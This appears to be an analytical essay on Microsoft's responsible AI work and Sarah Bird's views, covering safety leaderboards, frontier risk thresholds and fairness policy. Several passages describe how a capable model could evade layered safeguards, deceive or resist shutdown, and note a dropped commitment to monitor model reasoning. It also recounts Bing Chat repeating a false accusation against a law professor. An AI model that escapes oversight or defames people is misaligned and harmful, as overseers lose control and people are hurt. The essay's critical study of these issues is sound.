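1. Customers see a system that regularly makes mistakes, goes off task or produces harmful content as unfinished.
2. Safety work that starts at the beginning, alongside product development, need not delay the release.
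3. The trade-off between speed and safety is therefore false.

Bird had said something similar in March 2025, in Microsoft's *FYAI*: "I look at safety issues as a measure of quality."

The first premise has become more plausible over time. In a 2024 interview with Politico, Bird said that customers had not been asking about testing and evaluation as recently as six months earlier. In December 2025, Axios covered her appearance at an Axios event under the headline *AI customers demand responsible development, Microsoft exec says*. If both accounts are right, customers bought generative AI for a while without demanding much evidence that it was safe. Their demands also depend on which faults they know to ask about.

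Bird acknowledged that the second premise was not trivial to achieve and that Microsoft had spent years building systems it could reuse. But some of the speed came from finishing the testing after release. Bird told CTech in 2023 that Bing Chat "was not fully tested until it reached the users" and that the team then studied failures and adjusted the system every day.

The premise is also only about time, and safety can reduce usefulness too. Bird told Politico that building safety into a model makes it worse at some legitimate jobs, including writing the harmful prompts her own teams need for testing. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* opened with the observation that an agent can "perform perfectly" and still break a company's policies. That is a narrower idea of performance than Bird's idea of quality, but many buyers probably share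 it.

A bigger difficulty is that the person who buys an AI system is not always the person it harms. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely reported that someone had accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of sexual harassment. When a Washington Post reporter looked into it, ChatGPT refused to answer, but Microsoft's Bing Chat repeated the accusation, citing a column that Turley had written about the false story. Turley could not have prevented the damage by choosing another product. Asked about the case, Bird told CTech that the system still made mistakes and that researchers were working to reduce them.

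Harm to a small group can also be hard for a buyer to notice. If a speech-to-text system fails 5% of the time for most users but 30% of the time for the 2% who speak a particular dialect, its overall failure rate is only 5.5%.

Rare catastrophic misuse is harder still. A customer who asks for help with a weapon and gets it has no reason to complain about the product, and other customers see nothing wrong until there is an attack.

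Bird points to two safeguards that don't depend on customer complaints. Microsoft's AI red team gets access to new AI technology before anyone else in the company, so work on risks starts before or alongside work on products. Before release, reviewers check that teams have done the required tests. However, Microsoft ships thousands of AI features a year, and Bird said her experts may see a standard feature only at the final review. The process therefore works for unusual harms only if someone recognises early that a feature is not standard.

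Microsoft also requires teams to report any use that could affect people's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights to its Office of Responsible AI and take extra governance steps, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The rule could protect a loan applicant who never chose the lender's software. It is less clear that the rule would have helped Turley, because the false accusation came from an ordinary question to a search engine.

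Bird also argues for regulation. She told Politico that Microsoft had set rules for itself but not every organisation would, so protecting people's rights required a common standard.

These replies are stronger than the product-quality argument on harms that buyers don't feel, because they apply whether or not a customer cares. They also mean that Bird does not leave safety to the market. The product-quality argument gives a company a good commercial reason to fix the faults its customers can see, but rules are needed for the other faults.

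### The model safety leaderboard

In June 2025, Microsoft planned to add a safety ranking to its cloud platform so that customers could consider safety when choosing an AI model. The platform offered more than 1,900 models and already ranked models by quality, cost and speed. Bird told the Financial Times that the new ranking would let people "just directly shop and understand" what the models could do, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*.

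Verdict, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that the ranking would rest on two benchmarks, ToxiGen and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The version that Microsoft released on June 20 used a different one, HarmBench, and put ToxiGen and WMDP on separate leaderboards. Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, described what each measures:

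| | What it tests | Score | Sets the safety ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Whether prompts can get a model to produce harmful content | Share of attacks that succeed (lower is safer) | Yes |
| ToxiGen | Whether a model can tell toxic from harmless sentences about 13 minority groups | F1 (higher means better detection) | No |
| WMDP | What a model knows about sensitive areas of cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Accuracy (higher means more dangerous knowledge) | No |

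F1 combines the share of toxic sentences that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. It measures detection skill, and a model that recognises hate speech well may still write it on request. WMDP measures knowledge, which a model may have but refuse to share. Of the three, only HarmBench tests how a model responds to harmful requests.

Averaging the three scores would make little sense. If a new version of a model gains ten points on both ToxiGen and WMDP, it has become better at spotting hate speech and more knowledgeable about weapons. Whether that makes it safer depends on how it is used. A company moderating a forum would care mainly about the improvement in spotting hate speech, while one offering a public chemistry tutor should worry about the added weapons knowledge. The separate leaderboards let customers start from the application, as Bird advised for fairness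 metrics in 2019.

The overall ranking still combines different kinds of harm. HarmBench covers chemical and biological weapons, cybercrime, harassment and copyright, among other topics, and Microsoft aggregates results from three groups of tests, covering standard harmful behaviours, contextual ones and copyright violations. If it weights the groups equally, a model with attack success rates of 2%, 4% and 30% ties with one that scores 12% on all three, even though the first model's failures mostly involve copying protected text and the second complies with standard harmful requests six times as often.

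Microsoft's safety ranking largely leaves out fairness, so a model could rank first and still have the faults that Fairlearn was built to find. HarmBench includes harassment and bullying, but none of its seven categories is specifically about stereotyping, and it does not compare how well a model serves different groups.

Liu acknowledged that no single open-source benchmark can represent all of model safety and that most have problems such as saturation, where models score too well for the test to distinguish them. Chouldechova and colleagues' later warning about comparing attack success rates applies here too. Microsoft also published a chart for trading safety against quality. Three months later, Bird called the trade-off between safety and speed false, but she said in the same interview that the models on the platform had "different trade-offs" in quality, cost and safety. Customers who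 accept less safety for a better or cheaper model can use the leaderboard to find one.

### AGI, alignment and existential risk

Bird's remarks about more capable AI are brief, and most came in answer to broader questions. On December 18, 2024, the Financial Times' *Microsoft's Sarah Bird* reported her view that "core pieces" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, were still missing, and that she wanted the focus to be on augmenting human capabilities, not replicating them. The interview's introduction, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Microsoft's Sarah Bird*, gave the physical world as an example of what AGI still struggled with. In March 2025, Bird declined to predict the next breakthrough but told Microsoft's interviewer that "another major leap" was needed.

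Those are judgments about how far off AGI was, and they have little bearing on how dangerous it would be. Some serious risks could also arise before AGI. A model could help with a biological weapon while failing at tasks that a child can do, and Bird's red team was preparing for that risk in 2025.

In the Politico interview, Bird named alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) as the most overhyped technology in her field. She called it critical but objected to treating it as a "silver bullet" that would make other safeguards unnecessary. She had told CTech in 2023 that "no single technology can be the solution", and she prefers defence in depth, which means layering several safeguards.

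Layers of safeguards work best when they fail independently. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get through, but if the same attacks defeat all three, 10% do. People who worry about loss of control fear something like the second case, where a very capable system learns to avoid every safeguard. For them, alignment matters most because it concerns what the system would try to do if the other layers failed. Bird's objection to relying on alignment alone is sound, but it doesn't address this worry about relying on the other layers.

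In September 2025, Pioneers of AI asked Bird what it means to be human in a world of AI. Bird said that connecting with people still felt different from connecting with an AI system, and said, "I don't see it as creating some existential risk for us." Bird described AI as a tool like others before it, with many risks to address. Given the question, "existential" may have referred to people's sense of who they are as much as to their survival. The remark shows that Bird was not alarmed, but it is too slight to treat as a considered position on human extinction.

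Bird was more specific about who should have access to powerful models. Mukherjee's June 2026 article quotes her as saying that an open ecosystem, in which anyone can contribute and "inspect what's going on", is really important, but that developers should "offer this technology in a more controlled way". The article links her caution to frontier models and misuse. She made the remarks on a podcast that EINPresswire's *Responsible AI at Scale* (2026) described on March 10, so they are a few months older than the article.

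This fits Bird's division of duties. When a model runs on Microsoft's platform, the company can block replies and watch for someone who tries 1,000 times to get weapon instructions. Once people can download the model and run it themselves, they can leave those controls out. However, outsiders can inspect less of a hosted model, and Bird credits a published outside study, Gender Shades, led by a researcher at MIT, with helping to start Microsoft's responsible AI programme.

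## How Microsoft's account of responsible AI changed after 2023

Bird's teams work under company rules that Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI leads in writing. Since 2022, Microsoft has published enough of these rules to show which harms it prioritized at each stage, whether the rules covered a model, a product or a use, and what could stop a release. The documents describe the company's position rather than Bird's own views.

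### The 2022 Standard

The second version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, released in June 2022, set 17 goals for teams building AI systems (Microsoft, 2022). The rules covered a whole system and each of its intended uses. Fairness took up eight of the 27 pages, more than any other principle, while privacy and security shared one page that mostly pointed to other company policies. When Microsoft announced the Standard, the first example of harm it gave was speech recognition that worked worse for Black speakers.

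Each of the three kinds of fairness harm that Bird later described had its own goal. For quality of service, a team had to write down the largest acceptable performance gap between groups and any minimum performance that every group should get. For allocation, it had to set the largest acceptable difference in the rates at which groups received a resource. This goal covered finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance and social welfare.

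This second target is a form of demographic parity, so in the earlier loan example the team would have had to report the 16-point gap in approvals despite the equal error rates. It could then list "justifiable factors" for the gap, and the lender would presumably point to the different shares of creditworthy applicants. The Standard thus made a team with unequal approval rates responsible for explaining them, without settling which fairness metric is right.

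The third fairness goal, which covered stereotyping, demeaning or erasing groups, had no numerical target. Teams had to plan and run an evaluation and try to reduce these harms. Microsoft acknowledged that methods for reducing them were less developed than those for the other two goals. The third goal, though the loosest, became the most relevant of the three eight months later, when the company launched a chatbot, a kind of product in which such harms are common.

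A team that missed a fairness target could still release the system, but it had to reconsider the design, consult a lawyer about trade-offs, explain any remaining gap and disclose it to customers. Other parts of the Standard were stricter. Reviewers had to approve an impact assessment before development began. If evidence showed that a system was unfit for a use, the team had to stop promoting that use and then warn customers, fix the problem or discontinue the system. Microsoft cited this "fit for purpose" goal when it retired emotion prediction.

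### The new Bing and "Trustworthy AI"

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), last updated that April, covered a single product. It described new measurements for jailbreaks, harmful content and statements that the search results did not support. Microsoft tried to block hateful speech, among other outputs, but none of the measurements it named compared how well Bing served different groups of users. Microsoft said it had developed Bing in line with the 2022 Standard, so its teams may have made such comparisons without publishing them.

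Microsoft used a waitlist to limit the number of Bing users during the preview and required them to sign in. It did not publish a score that Bing had to reach before release. During the preview, Microsoft learned that very long chats could make Bing repetitive or give it the wrong tone, so it capped the number of exchanges per session. It also found that unsupported answers seemed more common for calculations, financial data and exact dates or prices. A gradual release can reveal faults that nobody predicted, but it exposes the first users to them.

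In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) promised to keep its high-risk models and applications "safe, secure, and within human control". It also adopted internal requirements for generative AI that year.

In September 2024 Microsoft began presenting its commitments as "Trustworthy AI", under the headings of security, privacy and safety. The new label did not replace the company's older principles, which included fairness, though leaving fairness out of the headings looks like a demotion. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), published in May 2024, listed fairness among six values, and its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) listed the same six.

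### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2025, applied to models before anyone had built them into a product. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. The framework tracked three capabilities: helping someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks, and completing expert-level tasks autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft left "longer-term or more speculative capabilities" to researchers.

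The process has five steps:

1. Microsoft runs general tests of reasoning, planning and software engineering during training, after it and before deployment. These show whether a model is advanced enough to need a closer look.
2. If it is, evaluators test for the tracked capabilities. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, because a determined attacker might do the same.
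3. They rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability.
4. A model rated low or medium can go ahead with suitable safeguards. A high or critical rating leads to further review, stronger security and more safety measures, after which evaluators test the model again.
5. Senior executives or their delegates decide on release. They need a written case that the risk is now low or medium and that the benefits outweigh what remains.

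If Microsoft finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough, it commits to pausing both development and deployment until it can. The most important boundary is therefore the one between medium and high:

| Capability | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known threat | Gives an expert meaningful help with a new threat, or someone with a general science education meaningful help with a known one |
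| Cyberattacks | Partly automates simple tasks, such as choosing targets, for a low-skilled attacker | Gives an attacker of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks |
| Autonomy | Does a few hours of software work but needs a person to handle complex errors | Does several days of general work and handles complex errors, or does most coding at an expert's level |

The commitment to pause is much stronger than anything in the 2022 fairness goals, but the test for triggering it is less precise. The two fairness goals with targets required a number, whereas the weapons boundary depends on the difference between "some assistance" and "meaningful uplift". Two careful evaluators could disagree about which side a model falls on. The problem is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below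 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Microsoft reasonably defends qualitative thresholds as flexible while evaluation methods are immature, but they leave a lot to the judgment of executives who also have products to sell.

Ordinary commercial work will probably test the autonomy threshold first, because many customers want a model that can do several days of programming, while few would pay for one that helps with nerve agents.

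The framework covers frontier models that Microsoft develops and outside models that it substantially fine-tunes. Many of its products use OpenAI's models. Microsoft has said that it reviews the safety of these models jointly with OpenAI, then checks the finished product itself before release.

The framework describes bias as a "residual risk" that depends on local law and on how people use the model. Microsoft expects developers who build products on the model to do much of the further testing. A good argument for this is that nobody can tell whether a general-purpose model allocates loans fairly until somebody uses it for loans, and Bird herself advised starting from the application in 2019. The argument is weaker for stereotyping, because a stereotype learned in training can turn up in every product built on the model. Fixing it once in the model would be more efficient than asking each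 developer to find it.

### The 2026 revision

A year later, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) added two capabilities to the list, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control occurs when a model undermines people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down, for instance through deception. Harmful manipulation means distorting people's beliefs or behaviour at scale.

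Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for either capability. It says it is still researching how to evaluate models for these capabilities and how much risk to accept, so it has not published a description of a "high" rating for loss of control. Two months earlier, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had found the same weakness across the industry: companies typically described research directions instead of safeguards against loss of control.

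Microsoft tracks capabilities that it believes could emerge in the short to medium term, so adding loss of control means it no longer treats that risk as merely speculative. New evidence may not be the main reason for the addition, since in the framework's change log Microsoft links the update to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in New York and California.

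The other changes were mixed. Microsoft added a round of screening after post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, and promised to publish material revisions within 30 days. It no longer requires evaluators to repeat the deeper assessment every six months. They now repeat it when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, although the initial screening still recurs at least every six months. Microsoft also removed a sentence about automatically monitoring models' written reasoning.

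Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". This is hard to reconcile with the new schedule, unless Microsoft's practice already differed from what it had published.

### Where fairness appears in 2026

Microsoft also rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, with one chapter for AI that the company develops and another for outside applications that it deploys. The first chapter is divided into models, platform services and applications. Some requirements apply to everything in a category, while others apply only in particular scenarios, such as frontier models, agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. This lets Microsoft add rules for a new risk without rewriting the rest.

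Microsoft describes this structure in the 2026 report but does not reproduce the fairness requirements, so readers cannot tell whether teams must still set a maximum gap between groups. The report does show where work on each kind of fairness harm now appears:

| Harm | Requirement in 2022 | Related work in the 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Worse service for some groups | A maximum gap between groups and any minimum performance level | Tests and data for underrepresented languages, including a speech-recognition leaderboard that covers 39 African languages |
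| Unfair allocation | A maximum difference in allocation rates | Extra review for systems that affect people's legal status or life opportunities |
| Stereotyping, demeaning or omission | An evaluation plan with no numerical target | Benchmarks for "fair representation of people" |

The last entry is the only place the report's main text names fairness as something to test. Much of the language work deals with the same kind of harm as the 2022 speech-recognition example, but Microsoft presents it as a matter of access to AI. The 2022 Standard recommended Fairlearn four times, but the main text of the 2026 report does not mention it and instead covers newer tools such as ASSERT.

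The report's case studies are more revealing than its list of benchmarks. For its image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, Microsoft named violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks. The 2022 goal on stereotyping would have applied to these models because they depict people. Microsoft may have tested for stereotypes, but it did not name stereotyping as a key risk.

Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions, is a better example of attention to differences between groups. Before release, the team interviewed people from different socio-economic backgrounds. The team then opened the service to selected adults in the United States, to match the people it had studied. This is a sensible fairness precaution, although Microsoft does not call it one.

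Microsoft has therefore kept fairness as a principle, but it has spread the practical work across several programmes and made it less prominent. Newer risks get more attention. In its post on the report, *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft says that it applies some of its most rigorous measures to systems with the strongest cyber capabilities.

### What the review numbers show

Microsoft requires teams to report high-stakes uses of AI, which it calls "Sensitive Uses", to its Office of Responsible AI. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft supported more than 450 reviews of Sensitive Uses and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, about a quarter of them in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features.

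The larger figure equals about ten generative AI reviews per working day. To handle this volume, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about a product and automatically assigns requirements based on the answers. It has added quality checks, which matter because a wrong early answer could send a risky product through a light review.

These figures show how much reviewing Microsoft does, but not how strict it is, because the company does not report how many products its reviewers rejected, delayed or sent back for major changes. The total would be 2,500 whether reviewers approved every product unchanged or blocked 500 of them.

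The case studies contain some evidence of strictness. While testing MAI-Image-1, the team found that the model might include children in a picture when the user had only asked for "people". The team tightened the filter for safety, knowing this would also block some harmless images. The report has no comparable example of a team restricting a product because it stereotyped people or served one group badly.

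### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft AI, the division under Mustafa Suleyman, has its own terms for advanced AI, which are not Bird's. In a November 2025 essay, Suleyman set out the goal of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within limits and serves people. The division followed this in September 2026 with a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on human control.

Bird and Suleyman both want AI to support people rather than replace them. Bird usually starts with a product and asks how often it fails, which is why she can call safety "a measure of quality", while Suleyman starts with AI that does not exist yet and asks what limits it should have. A defect rate is little help in setting those limits, because a system capable of escaping control might do so only once. But a commitment to human control is hard to check until someone turns it into tests, which is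 the sort of work Bird's teams do.

Microsoft was already concerned with human control in 2022, but what it means by human control has since changed. The 2022 Standard required the people overseeing a system to know when and how to override or interrupt it, and to watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. The main danger was an inattentive operator. The 2026 framework also considers the possibility that the model itself will resist human control.

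Microsoft's product reviews do not yet fully reflect the newer concern about loss of control. The company first gave MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model, to a small group of customers and opened a public preview in August 2026. When it described its tests of the model, it named harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the key risks. "Agentic risks" could include some loss of control, but Microsoft did not list it separately. So far, the company's tests of its own advanced models look closer to Bird's approach than Suleyman's language would suggest.

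### The Ethics and Society team

Critics argue that ethics lost standing at technology companies just as the companies sped up work on AI products. In *What will it take for AI to be used responsibly?*, Alayande and Hampton (2023) pointed to layoffs of ethics teams at large firms and to stalled corporate investment in responsible AI. Microsoft became part of this debate when it closed its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft has a new way to keep ChatGPT ethical*. It had launched the new Bing a month earlier.

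The closure is undisputed. In Microsoft's post *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 1, 2023), Crampton referred to "our former Ethics & Society team" and said its early work had helped the company get where it was. She argued that no single team or discipline could meet Microsoft's objectives. Microsoft also said that more people were working on responsible AI than in 2017 and that it planned to hire more.

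Crampton's argument resembles Bird's 2019 comparison with security, which also spread responsibility beyond the specialists. Microsoft has kept to that model and now has responsible AI "champions" inside its product groups who help colleagues apply the Standard. They are closer to the engineering work than a central ethics team would be, so they are better placed to catch problems early. But they also belong to the groups whose products they help assess, which could make it harder for them to object to a launch.

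The staffing figures show growth since 2017, but they do not rule out a cut in 2022 or 2023. A larger total could also include more security testers and fewer people working on fairness. The 2026 report gives neither a total headcount nor a budget for responsible AI.

The critics are right that a dedicated ethics team disappeared and that fairness became less prominent in Microsoft's documents. It is harder to show that fairness came to matter less in release decisions, because even in 2022 a team could miss its fairness target, explain the gap and still launch.
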